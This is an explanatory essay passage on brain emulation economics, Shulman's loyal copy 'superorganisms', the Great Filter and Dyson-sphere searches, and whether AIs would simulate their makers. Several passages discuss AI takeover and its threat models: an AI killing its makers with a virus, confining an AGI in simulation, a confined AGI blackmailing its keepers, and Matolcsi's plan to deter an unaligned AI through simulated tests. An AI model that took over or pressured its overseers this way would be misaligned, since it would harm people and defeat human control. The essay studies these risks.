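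An emulated worker's main expense is the computer she runs on, so competition pushes her wage towards the cost of hardware. Wages need not fall immediately. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an earlier phase in which machines do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and human wages rise because better machines make the remaining human work more productive. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Living people who had only their labour to sell would then struggle to support themselves, while those who owned land or shares could become very rich.

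They could become rich because the whole economy would grow so fast. A company can build machines quickly, but raising and training the people who use them takes about two decades. If factories could produce workers too, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012) suggests the economy might double every month or even every week. Hanson's *The Age of Em* suggests every few weeks. The world economy took about 1,000 years to double in the farming era and now takes about 15 years. Another speedup of the same size would cut the doubling time to just under three months, though one earlier speedup is weak evidence for the next.

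At 2% annual growth, it would take 330 years to reach the energy production needed to run a billion simulated people on present chips. That is nine and a half doublings, so it would take less than ten months if production doubled every month. But monthly doubling requires mines, power stations and chip factories that can all reproduce themselves in a month, and extra engineers cannot speed up every physical process. Even if production doubled only every year, the pace of the proposed lunar factory, it would take less than ten years.

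Hanson also expects some emulated people to run much faster than others. He assumes that the cost of running a mind rises in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times normal speed. A company of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates needs 21 people in its top three ranks. One manager running 21 times as fast could do all their jobs, and those ranks would no longer need meetings among themselves. A plumber could make a thousand copies of himself each morning and send each to a two-hour job. All but one copy would end when the work was done, and the one that continued would remember working only two hours each day.

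On AI chips of the mid-2020s, a detailed emulation could run at only about five times normal speed, so the plumber is more realistic than the manager. Much faster minds would need different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

### What an emulated worker would cost

This economy can start only when an emulated worker costs less than a living one. On present chips, an emulated worker would cost about $40,000 an hour (range $20,000 to $80,000). The same chips could run her at five times normal speed, which would reduce the cost to $8,000 per hour of work. A living senior professional might charge $200 an hour. The cost therefore has to fall 40-fold if the emulated professional always runs at five times normal speed, or 200-fold if she runs at normal speed. If the price of computing halves every two years, that would take about 11 to 15 years.

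The economy of copies needs more efficient chips as well as cheaper ones, because the electricity alone would be expensive. Emulating one person draws 14 megawatts, which costs $1,400 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the emulation ran at five times normal speed, the electricity would still cost $280 per hour of work. At the estimated efficiency limit of conventional chips, the electricity would cost $7 an hour.

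For a decade or more, emulation would probably be so expensive that only a few research subjects and billionaires would be emulated. During that time, the civilization would still have to enforce its ban on AGI with biological officials and an ordinary economy.

Employers would have a very strong reason to want the ban lifted. For the price of one emulated person, they could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at $16 to $32 an hour each. Under a ban, such a model can't do everything a person can. But if someone developed an AGI that needed no more hardware than one of those copies, an employer could replace an emulated professional for between 1/250 and 1/2,500 of the cost.

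Cheaper chips wouldn't change that ratio, because they would cut both costs by the same factor. If chips became 200 times cheaper, running an emulated professional would cost $200 an hour in chip time, and running the AI would cost 8 to 16 cents. Emulated people could then compete with living ones, but they would still be far too expensive to compete with AGI.

Hardware designed for brains could narrow the gap. A machine as efficient as a living brain would use 20 watts, which costs a fifth of a cent an hour in electricity, while the electricity for 8 to 16 of today's AI chips costs 56 cents to $1.12 an hour. Emulated people might be cheaper than AI if AI could not use this hardware, but engineers could probably run brain-like AI on it and leave out any parts of the brain a job didn't need.

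Companies could also record an emulated accountant at work and train a smaller neural network to do what she does. Imitating a few seconds of behaviour resembles ordinary machine learning, but nobody knows whether the method would work for months of behaviour. If it worked for every kind of job, the result would be AGI, even if the companies were only trying to reduce their payrolls.

Emulated workers would have reason to resist AGI. A biological accountant who loses her job to AI can look for another job or live on benefits, but an emulated accountant with no savings could lose the computer that keeps her alive. If emulated people could vote, or made up most of the police, they might enforce a ban on AGI more firmly than biological people would. The owners of the hardware, however, would have an interest in allowing AGI.

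### Less time on the calendar

Once the copies were cheap to run, they could do AI research. Suppose AGI requires another million years of researchers' work. 20,000 people would finish in 50 years, while 100,000 emulated researchers running at five times normal speed would finish in two. Even if extra researchers didn't help, running emulations of the original 20,000 at that speed would cut the wait to ten years, though the emulations would experience 50.

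Some work would not speed up so much. A researcher who thinks five times as fast has to wait just as long for a new chip factory. But AI research happens mostly on computers, and a rapidly growing economy would also provide more computers.

Even a short wait for AGI could seem extremely long to the fastest emulated minds. Hanson says that an economy that doubles every week might seem to them to double only once in a thousand years, which implies that they run at about 50,000 times normal human speed. If AGI arrived two years after they did, they would have experienced about 100,000 years by then.

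A ban on AGI might not last if emulated people think much faster than normal, because coups, quarrels and changes of policy could become more frequent, although asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions would not. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing in each year that its enforcers experience, it has a 95% chance of lasting one calendar year when they run at five times normal speed, but less than a one in 20,000 chance at a thousand times normal speed.

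Mass simulation could still happen in a short period. A billion emulated people running at five times normal speed would together live ten billion years in two calendar years. That is about 0.2% of all the years humans have ever lived, which would be enough to count as a mass simulation of people, though not as a simulation of human history.

### Copies that trust one another

Emulation could make it easier for a single group to take over. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, begins with what an employer could do if workers accepted deletion. The employer could save a copy of a worker when she was rested and concentrating well, then run a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete it afterwards. Every hour of work would be one of her best, which might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could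 also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best one and delete the rest.

Most people would refuse to live like this, but an employer needs only a few who agree. In a survey that Shulman cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life and work.

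Competition would then favour self-sacrificing copies. Suppose most emulated workers earn $10 an hour and spend all of it on their hardware. If a group of self-sacrificing copies can produce $12 of work an hour on the same hardware, the group can offer $11 an hour for that hardware, and the other workers can no longer afford to run. Shulman calls such groups superorganisms and thinks they could come to make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market.

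They could also trust one another to an unusual degree, because copies of one saved state begin with the same loyalties. Their leaders could test some of them in staged situations, inspect their software, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before her experiences changed her loyalties. A government could use billions of such copies as soldiers, police and officials with little fear of mutiny.

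Countries that banned these practices might fall behind those that allowed them. An economy a year ahead of an otherwise identical one is about 5% larger at today's growth rate, but 4,096 times larger if economies double every month. Shulman adds that superorganisms would be more willing to fight. He imagines an attack that would destroy a rival but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies as soon as it had rebuilt the hardware.

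A singleton could also form by agreement. Two governments made up of different superorganisms could set up joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides. They could limit the inspectors to short, public messages and regularly restore them to an earlier saved state, so that they carried no secrets home. If more governments joined, the inspection system could become a singleton without a war.

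A singleton of this kind could be very good at preventing AGI. Shulman imagines up to one loyal copy watching each of the other residents. The singleton could enforce a democratic constitution and a ban on dangerous technology, or it could enforce a permanent dictatorship.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that families and firms usually share values more closely than nations do, and that the world as a whole shares them least. Finding and correcting every difference in a huge organisation may take more effort than the extra unity is worth. Humans are also already well adapted to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

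Constantly returning to one saved worker would also have a drawback. If some copies become surgeons and others become engineers, there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that relies on its best all-round worker would then do worse than specialists at nearly every task.

Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. Before being copied, a person can agree that the copy will end when the copy can no longer pay for hardware. Emulated people need property rights anyway, to stop others from stealing or enslaving copies of them. Hanson therefore expects organisations somewhat larger than today's, but no world-spanning superorganism.

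Shulman had challenged this picture in an online debate with Hanson in 2008. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all experts in one programming language. When a better language replaces it, none of them can pay for the computer she runs on. If they fight for their lives, the computers' owners may lose everything. If the owners can make millions of Alices accept death quietly, somebody could use the same methods to build an obedient army.

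Hanson answered that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and great inequality without living under totalitarian rule. Owners could also avoid trouble by replacing workers gradually, training copies of the same person for several trades, or letting other copies of Alice decide when to switch off the unwanted ones. In his 2012 talk, he suggested retiring unwanted copies at a thousandth of normal speed, which would cost very little.

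Hanson makes a good case that ordinary competition need not end with one clan owning everything, but his case is weaker when a government sets out to take control. A ruler could leave the economy to varied, inventive workers and use identical copies only as police and soldiers, who don't need to invent much. One guard for every hundred residents would add about 1% to the society's computing costs. An international authority could try to stop anyone from building such a force, but an authority strong enough to succeed everywhere would itself be a singleton.

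### What competition could remove

Even without a war or a dictator, competition might gradually eliminate the people. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines engineers learning to split an emulated mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An emulated woman who is bad at arithmetic hires an arithmetic module. Later she hires others to choose her words, manage her money and make her decisions. People who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The eventual result may be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

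This would also be a route to AGI, which would gradually replace the society's simulated people through individual purchases. A collection of modules that engineers have selected, trained and joined together is no longer a copy of anyone's brain. If it can do nearly all human cognitive work, it is AGI, even if every module began as a copy of part of someone's brain.

In a second scenario that Bostrom describes, the workers are still conscious but have lost nearly everything they enjoy. Humour, friendship, art and play were useful to our ancestors, or at least did them no great harm, but the most productive emulated worker might be one who does only dull, repetitive work. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of another part of Bostrom's 2014 book, adds that such minds might live much like slaves, and that selection might favour those who liked living that way. This would still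 be a mass simulation of people, but it could also be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen. Complete human-like minds may be the most efficient, because their abilities have to fit together. Hobbies might also survive as a way to show off intelligence or wealth, as a peacock's tail shows off health. But Bostrom suspects that emulated people could prove their qualities using fewer resources, for example by letting an auditor inspect them. He concludes that if free competition leads to the loss of everything people value, only a singleton could prevent it, by controlling how minds reproduce and change.

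Shulman's joint inspectors could create that singleton. The society might then avoid both AGI and a slow catastrophe by accepting a power that nobody could challenge. If it refused, it would depend on competition being less harmful than Bostrom feared and on separate governments being able to prevent AGI by treaty.

### Two dangerous changes

Emulation doesn't remove the danger of AGI if somebody builds AGI later. A civilization that develops emulation first has to survive the arrival of emulated people and then the arrival of AGI, which Bostrom calls a second transition. A civilization that develops AGI first faces only one transition.

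The second transition, from emulation to AI, might be easier for a society of emulated people than for us. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks it should be less explosive, since emulated people would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. They would probably find AI easier to control if the difference in ability was smaller, especially if they had become more intelligent than living humans. The group leading in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rivals rushing it. This advantage depends on one group having a large lead, which also makes a singleton likely.

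Whether the total risk is lower depends on how much easier the second transition becomes. If e is the risk of catastrophe from emulation, and a is the risk from AGI afterwards, the chance of a catastrophe at one stage or the other is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − e) × (1 − a)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that building AGI first carries a 20% risk. If emulation carries an 8% risk and lowers the later risk from AGI to 10%, the total is about 17%, so emulation first is safer. If emulation and the later AGI each carry a 12% risk, the total is about 23%, so emulation first is more dangerous even though each risk is well below 20%. With an 8% risk from emulation, emulation first is safer only if it lowers the later risk from AGI to below about 13%.

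Bostrom thinks emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but he finds it unclear whether it would reduce the total. A civilization that mainly wants to simulate people before it has AGI could run the simulations between the two transitions, so for that goal it needs to survive only the first. In the 12% example, it has a 77% chance of surviving both transitions, compared with 80% if it built AGI directly, but an 88% chance of surviving the first. If the emulated society then grows quickly enough, a billion people could live on its computers before anybody builds AGI.

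## What does the absence of visible aliens show?

A civilization that grew as fast as an economy of emulated people might soon spread beyond its own planet, and astronomers might detect the heat from its computers. They have found no such civilization, whether of biological people, emulated people or AI. This suggests that civilizations which expand on a huge scale are very rare in the part of the universe we can observe. It is little evidence about whether AGI usually comes before mass simulation, because most explanations for the absence of visible aliens work equally well whichever comes first. It also doesn't show that nobody runs mass simulations, since the heat from simulating even every human life so far would be too faint for the searches to detect.

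### The Great Filter

Telescopes can detect the light of about 10^22 stars, and none of it shows clear signs of a civilization that has spread through space. For a star to produce one, it needs a suitable planet, life has to start there, intelligence has to evolve, and the resulting civilization has to survive long enough to leave. If p_1, p_2 and so on are the chances of passing each step, then:

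expected number of visible civilizations = 10^22 × p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Since we see no aliens, the chances of passing each step, multiplied together, are probably no more than about one in 10^22. Robin Hanson named whatever makes this number so small the Great Filter. It could be one nearly impossible step, or five steps that each have a one in 25,000 chance of success.

If life hardly ever starts, humanity has already passed the filter. If nearly all civilizations destroy themselves soon after reaching humanity's level, humanity will probably do the same. *Superintelligence 27* reports that the self-indication assumption, one way of reasoning from our own existence, favors a filter in the future. Suppose that either one civilization in the universe ever reaches our level, or a billion do and then all fail. Under this assumption, which is open to doubt, the odds of the second theory rise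 about a billionfold because it has more observers.

A commenter on the same page adds that this reasoning must allow for the possibility that we are in a simulation. If we are, the stars may be a backdrop, and the empty sky may show only what the simulators chose to include.

### Is AI the filter?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI stops nearly every civilization. AI can improve quickly because its progress depends mostly on computation, while settling other planets requires slow work on difficult physical problems. A civilization will therefore probably develop superintelligent AI while it still lives on one planet. The AI might then release a deadly virus, or automated weapons might turn a small conflict into a nuclear war.

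Garrett suggests that a technical civilization typically lasts 100–200 years. To compare this with the results of radio searches, he uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilizations appear in our galaxy by how long each can communicate. On optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, one appears every hundred years, so the number at any time is:

N = 0.01 per year × L ≈ 1 to 2

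L is the lifetime in years. With so few civilizations in the whole galaxy, it is unsurprising that radio searches have found nothing.

But a short typical lifetime does not explain why nobody has spread through the galaxy. At one new civilization per century, about 100 million would have appeared in ten billion years. If only one in a million survived AI, that would leave 100 civilizations, many with billions of years to expand. To explain why we see none, AI would have to stop practically every civilization. Garrett notes that biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the chances of life and intelligence. If they are right, civilizations may be so rare that we would see none even if AI never stopped any.

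*Superintelligence 27* reports a different objection from Kenzi Amodei. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would be as visible as they would have been, so their destruction would explain the silence only if something also stopped the AI. Garrett assumes that the disaster ends both biological and machine civilization, which a nuclear war might do. But an AI that deliberately killed its makers with a virus would presumably be able to survive without them, and Garrett himself thinks machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel.

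Kenzi Amodei concludes that people should worry somewhat less about AI and more about other dangers, especially those that come before it. AGI may also be harder to build than it looks. But another commenter argues that the other known dangers don't seem nearly deadly enough to account for much of the filter, which makes it more likely that the filter is in our past.

The objection applies only to AI that expands visibly, for example by rebuilding galaxies. A third commenter suggests that an AI might consume all life on its planet and never leave, and the absence of visible aliens is not evidence against that. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses the idea that AI would stay at home because it lacked the human desire for prestige, and argues that this depends on the AI's goals. An AI with the goal of preserving life or knowledge would have reason to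 send out at least a few quiet probes, which might cross the galaxy without anyone on Earth noticing.

### Searches for energy collectors

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilizations by their waste heat. A civilization that surrounded its star with solar collectors would eventually turn most of the energy it captured into heat, which would escape as infrared light. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, though it would probably be a swarm of separate collectors. The method could detect a civilization of biological people, emulated people or AI, whether or not it wanted to be noticed.

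*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. The team compared the roughly 320,000 that had usable infrared measurements with 220,745 models of stars partly covered by collectors, and about 11,000 matched. After removing stars in dusty clouds, unreliable measurements and other likely mistakes, they inspected the remaining 368 by eye. In 328 of these, light from another object had blended with the star's. Seven stars passed every check, all of them red dwarfs, which are small and dim.

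In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars that had narrowly failed the original tests. All ten looked like ordinary red dwarfs. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but the team's spectra showed no clear signs of youth.

The extra infrared light probably comes from distant galaxies behind the stars. The survey telescope, WISE, blurs together objects less than about six arcseconds apart at one of the key wavelengths and twelve at the other. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Radio observations had already traced candidate G's infrared light to a galaxy. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), also in *Project Hephaistos*, then examined candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star and no sign of extra infrared light from the stars themselves.

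The evidence for the other seven is less complete. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong evidence of background galaxies for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and ambiguous evidence for F, H and J. They found no convincing evidence for candidate I. But without the Webb results, they had found none for D either, so candidate I may well have a hidden galaxy too.

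The original team had expected only about two such coincidences. They calculated how often a suitable galaxy would lie behind a star and applied that rate to the 200,000 stars with clear infrared detections. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have entered that group only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences. That is an overestimate, because other checks would have caught some of them. Even so, Zackrisson and colleagues think background galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

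Other searches have found no convincing Dyson spheres either. *A Data-Driven Search For Mid-Infrared Excesses Among Five Million Main-Sequence FGK Stars* (Contardo and Hogg, 2024) examined 4.9 million stars, most of them roughly like the Sun, and found infrared excesses consistent with dust from colliding planets. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) used a much larger sample of about 100 million objects. Its tightest limit was that at most about one in 100,000 stars could have large collectors.

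A civilization that had covered many of its galaxy's stars with energy collectors would change the galaxy's light. The collectors would absorb starlight and give off the same amount of energy as infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) looked for this change in 129 nearby galaxies. The team fitted each galaxy's starlight and infrared together, along with the effects of dust and black holes, and could explain the light from every galaxy without collectors. They concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors capturing a quarter of their starlight.

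*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers about 20,000 galaxies and gives an upper limit on waste heat of 1.7–2.9% of starlight. But Curtis and colleagues object that this limit compares a typical galaxy's infrared light with the Milky Way's starlight, instead of measuring how much each galaxy's own stars have dimmed. The study also excludes galaxies with unusual infrared colours, and one of those might contain a civilization.

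### Could anyone see a mass simulation?

The 2024 search covered only collectors that captured at least a tenth of a star's light. For a star like the Sun, a tenth is 3.8 × 10^25 watts, which is 2.7 billion times the power needed to simulate a billion people on present chips. For a red dwarf with 0.15% of the Sun's output, a tenth is still about four million times the power needed.

The searches may also have looked for heat at the wrong temperature. Garrett notes in *Slysh haloes* (2026) that they mostly covered structures between about 100 and 600 kelvin (−173°C to 327°C). At 10 kelvin, a computer near Landauer's limit could erase thirty times as many bits per joule as at room temperature. A civilization might therefore put its computers far from its star, where they would stay cold without refrigeration.

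Cold computers need huge radiators, because each square metre gives off very little heat. At 300 kelvin, a billion-person simulation on present chips would need about 15 million square kilometres of radiator, slightly less than the area of Russia. At 12 kelvin, it would need about 12,000 times the Earth's surface area. The astronomer Jason Wright expects waste heat to be warm because colder radiators would take so much material. In his model, doubling the computing power of a complete shell takes sixteen times as much mass. Garrett replies that a long-lived civilization might care more about saving energy than about saving mass.

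Garrett estimates that existing observations of nearby stars at longer wavelengths could reveal cold structures giving off about 10^20 watts. This is far more sensitive than the 2024 search, but still not enough to detect any of the three sizes of mass simulation:

| Simulation on chips of the mid-2020s | Power | Increase needed for the 2024 search, at a Sun-like star | Increase needed for Garrett's cold search |
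|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand people | 1.4 × 10^10 W | 2.7 million billion times | 7 billion times |
| A billion people | 1.4 × 10^16 W | 2.7 billion times | 7,000 times |
| Every human life so far, all at once | 1.4 × 10^18 W | 27 million times | 70 times |

More efficient computers would be even fainter. A civilization could also do far more than this without being seen by spreading the work over a long time. Running a million complete human histories over a million years would take an average of about 6 × 10^19 watts on present chips, just under Garrett's limit. So a civilization could run as many simulations as in the earlier example of Bostrom's argument without either search detecting it.

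### Rare, distant or dormant

Civilizations may rarely arise. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that people expect a crowded galaxy because they put single best guesses into the Drake equation and ignore how uncertain those guesses are. Suppose a galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and life is equally likely to start on one in a thousand of them or on one in 10^20. The two predictions average five million planets with life, but there is about a 50% chance that the galaxy has none. When the three researchers used realistic uncertainties, they found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and perhaps in the observable universe.

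Expanding civilizations may also exist but not have reached us yet, an idea Hanson and colleagues developed in 2021. If a civilization a billion light-years away expands at 99% of the speed of light, it arrives only about ten million years after the light from its first projects. We see nothing until that light arrives, and there may be no young species left here to look once the civilization itself does. At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years, so this explanation works best if civilizations expand very fast.

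Other civilizations might be lying dormant until the universe is colder, so that they can do as much computing as possible. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this idea, which is called the aestivation hypothesis. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature halves whenever the universe doubles in size, which should happen roughly every 12 billion years. Each halving would let a civilization erase up to twice as many bits with the energy it had saved.

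Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting is unnecessary. As Garrett explains, they argue that the universe has plenty of places to put the disorder that computing produces, so computing now need not use more energy than computing later. Garrett adds that a dormant civilization would still need working machines to look after its property. It would also have little reason to postpone a billion-person simulation, which would use a tiny fraction of one star's energy.

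### Why silence cannot settle the order

To learn from the empty sky whether emulation usually comes before AGI, one has to ask how likely an empty sky would be in each case:

new odds = old odds × P(empty sky if emulation comes first) / P(empty sky if AGI comes first)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilizations are so rare that the sky would be empty in either case. If they are common, suppose the chance of an empty sky is 10% when emulation comes first but only 1% when AGI does, because AI is keener to expand. The two probabilities are then:

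Emulation first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55

AGI first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

The likelihood ratio is only 1.09, so someone who thought there was a 7% chance that emulation usually comes first should raise it to about 7.6%. If she were 99% sure that civilizations are common, the same figures would raise it to 29%, but nobody has good grounds for being that sure. We also don't know whether AI would be more inclined to expand than emulated people. If emulated people were more inclined to expand, the absence of visible aliens would be evidence that AGI usually comes first.

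## If AGI comes first, who would run the simulations?

On Earth, AGI will probably arrive before brain emulation, and the same may be true for nearly every civilization. That would prevent mass simulation only if AGI ended the civilization and left nothing that could run computers. An AGI that served its makers would make simulations easier to run, and one that replaced them might have its own reasons to simulate people. Some people hope to use such simulations to make AI safer, but their plans mostly require a civilization that has already survived AGI.

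### Three outcomes of AGI

If AGI does what its makers want, they would soon have most of the technologies that are physically possible. If this outcome were common, Bostrom's first proposition, that almost no civilizations reach a posthuman stage, would be false. Whether anyone then simulated the past would depend on what people wanted and allowed, which is the subject of his second proposition. They might well forbid it, since a faithful replay of history would include every famine. A government with an obedient superintelligence could enforce such a ban everywhere.

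Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, think such scruples would mostly change who runs the simulations. If kind AIs refuse to recreate suffering, indifferent and cruel ones can still recreate it. In their example, the refusal lowers the chance that we are simulated only from 99.999% to 99.9%. A kind AI might also simulate a painful past by switching off people's experiences during intense pain and leaving them with faint false memories of it.

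If AGI kills its makers and survives them, Bostrom's first proposition is true as he worded it, but we may still be in a simulation, because the AI can run simulations itself. Turchin and colleagues rewrite the argument to allow for this. In their version, either we are in a simulation, or civilizations, AIs and natural processes almost never create such simulations anywhere. Human extinction matters much less in this version, because an alien AI that had never met us could still simulate people like us, much as game designers invent dragons. Our extinction would matter mainly as evidence about other civilizations, since if we were bound to die out, they probably would be too.

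AGI clearly stops simulations only if it destroys both the civilization and itself, for instance by starting a war that wrecks the power stations and chip factories. Even that has to happen nearly everywhere. Let s be the share of civilizations that AGI serves and r the share it replaces, and let n_s and n_r be the average number of simulated histories that follow in each case. Then:

simulated histories per real history = s × n_s + r × n_r

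Suppose that out of 1,000 civilizations, AGI ends 900, replaces 99 and serves one, which bans simulations. If one in a hundred of the AIs that replaced their makers runs a million simulations, the average per AI, n_r, is 10,000, and there are 990 simulated histories for each real one. To reduce that ratio to one simulated history per real one, AGI would have to end all but about one in ten thousand civilizations.

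### Why would an AI simulate people?

An AI that had replaced its makers would need some reason to simulate them. Turchin and colleagues list possible purposes for simulations and guess how many each would require:

| Purpose | What the simulation would do | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Keep a new AGI inside a virtual world | Tens to thousands |
| Blackmail | Let a confined AGI copy its keepers, so that they doubt whether they are real | Tens to thousands |
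| Learning human values | Work out what people want by simulating them | A few |
| The origin of AGI | Replay the arrival of AGI under different conditions | Perhaps trillions |
| Training data | Give a new AI experience to learn from | Fairly few |
| Resurrection | Recreate the dead from the records they left | Possibly one |

They also expect some simulations to be made for entertainment and others to test how often civilizations destroy themselves, which would help an AI work out why it sees no aliens.

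They call replays of AGI's arrival "singularity simulations" and expect them to be among the most common. An AI might use them to check whether new versions of itself were safe. It might also use them to learn what other AIs in the universe were like, so that it could predict what AIs it could never contact would do and cooperate with them. The figure of trillions comes from a different purpose, which they call "Nelson's attack". People would ask a future benevolent AI to simulate every kind of hostile AI that might have arisen. A real hostile AI would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations, which might deter it from harming anyone.

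So the largest number in the list depends on people requesting a plan and a friendly AI carrying it out. An AI that had killed its makers and was only curious about its origins might learn enough from a few thousand replays.

Trillions of simulations would be feasible, though. Turchin and colleagues suggest that each would only need to cover about 150 years of history, from the early twentieth century to the arrival of AGI. With an average of five billion people alive, each simulation would include 2.4 × 10^19 seconds of human life. On hardware as efficient as a living brain, emulating the people in a trillion such simulations would take 5 × 10^32 joules, which the Sun gives off in two weeks. On AI chips of the mid-2020s, the same emulations would take all the Sun's output for nearly 28,000 years.

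The simulations would probably stop soon after AGI appeared in them, because the new AI would try to run its own singularity simulations and the computing needed would grow explosively. Turchin and colleagues therefore expect anyone in such a simulation to have at most a few hundred years left, unless the simulators move people somewhere else when it ends.

A civilization with mass simulation but no AGI could not run a singularity simulation to the end, because an AGI inside a simulation is still an AGI. It could replay the early twenty-first century, but it would have to stop before anyone inside built AGI. Its motives would also differ from an AI's, since it might want to study history, see dead relatives again or, as White suggests, work out how to survive. It would therefore add to the number of simulated people that Bostrom's argument counts, but they would have less reason to expect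 that they lived just before AGI.

### Might there be few simulations of ancestors?

One objection from 2026 is that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computers than simulating the lives of its makers. It could use them to run blissful minds, or to prepare to fight or bargain with other superintelligences. Similarly, a billionaire could pay people to sort thousands of stones into prime-numbered piles, but has no reason to. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated people in general, calling them highly speculative because they serve no obvious need and might be controversial.

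The lack of an obvious need for AIs to simulate people is only weak evidence that they wouldn't, because their minds would be so different from ours. Biologists would love to watch a simulation of how life began, although they have little in common with the first cells. An AI might be just as curious about the species that built it. A few curious AIs would be enough for mass simulations if each could easily run a million.

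The simulation argument requires many more ancestor simulations than real histories, however many other simulations there are. The same objection claims that the argument also assumes, without saying so, that advanced civilizations run mostly ancestor simulations. But our world has a consistent past and no visible simulators, which is presumably untrue of most invented worlds, so we can leave those worlds out of the comparison. Suppose that for each real history there are 1,000 ancestor simulations and a million fantasy worlds with dragons. Someone who sees a consistent past and no dragons can ignore the fantasy worlds, and simulated people in her position still outnumber real ones by 1,000 to one.

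The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs capable of producing simulated experiences would produce poor, fragmented and chaotic ones, so rich and coherent experience like ours is somewhat more likely outside a simulation. One objection is that simulators would want their worlds to be coherent, but Schwarz answers that nobody has shown there are any simulators. His answer is fair if simulated minds arise by accident. But an AI that wanted to learn how AGI arises would need a coherent world, since it could learn nothing about its origins from a chaotic one.

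### Paying AIs to spare their makers

A civilization that survives AGI could also use simulations to protect civilizations that don't. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and later settles much of the universe, it should spend a small part of its resources simulating societies about to build AGI. In these simulations, an AI with other goals takes control, and the simulators watch how it treats the people.

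The simulators reveal themselves to the AI and give it ten planets in the real universe if it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs, leaves people alone and changes its own code so that people can live freely on their planet for at least a billion years. It has to change its code before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it harms people, or tries to test whether its world is simulated before changing its code, the simulators stop it and at best give it a computer to run on.

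Now consider an AI that really has taken over a planet. Suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible and sees planets only as raw material. If p is its probability of being in one of these simulations, sparing the people pays when:

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

That is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose one civilization in a thousand succeeds and runs a million simulations, while AI takes over in all the others. There would then be about 1,000 simulated takeovers for each real one, so p would be about 99.9%. The simulators would owe at most ten million planets, and our galaxy alone probably has more than a hundred billion.

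Matolcsi admits that this is not really a trick, despite the title. People in lucky worlds would be giving up resources to save people in unlucky ones, and they might give up ten planets to save one. Someone who wanted only to maximise total happiness would consider that a bad deal.

The AI might also lose more than one planet by sparing people, because using the whole Earth as a factory might let it start spreading through space sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that competition from expanding aliens could raise the loss to one part in a hundred million, and thinks simulators could offer more than that.

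A civilization with mass simulation but no AGI could not carry out this plan, because an AI able to take over a simulated world would be an AGI. An AI that finds itself in control of a planet can therefore rule out being simulated by a civilization that avoids AGI, unless that civilization is testing its first one. Such a civilization would give this AI almost no extra reason to behave well, however many people it simulated.

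### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that survivors could afford to pay. He reasons in terms of many-worlds quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches, some with more weight than others. A 20% chance of surviving AGI need not mean that humanity survives in 20% of the branches. Perhaps it fails in nearly all of them, or succeeds in nearly all of them, and we don't know which. If humanity is 75 lucky coin flips away from success, the successful branches have a weight of:

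(1/2)^75 ≈ 1 in 4 × 10^22

Even if the survivors traded away all of the roughly 10^22 stars they could see, they could not get even one star for the losers in return.

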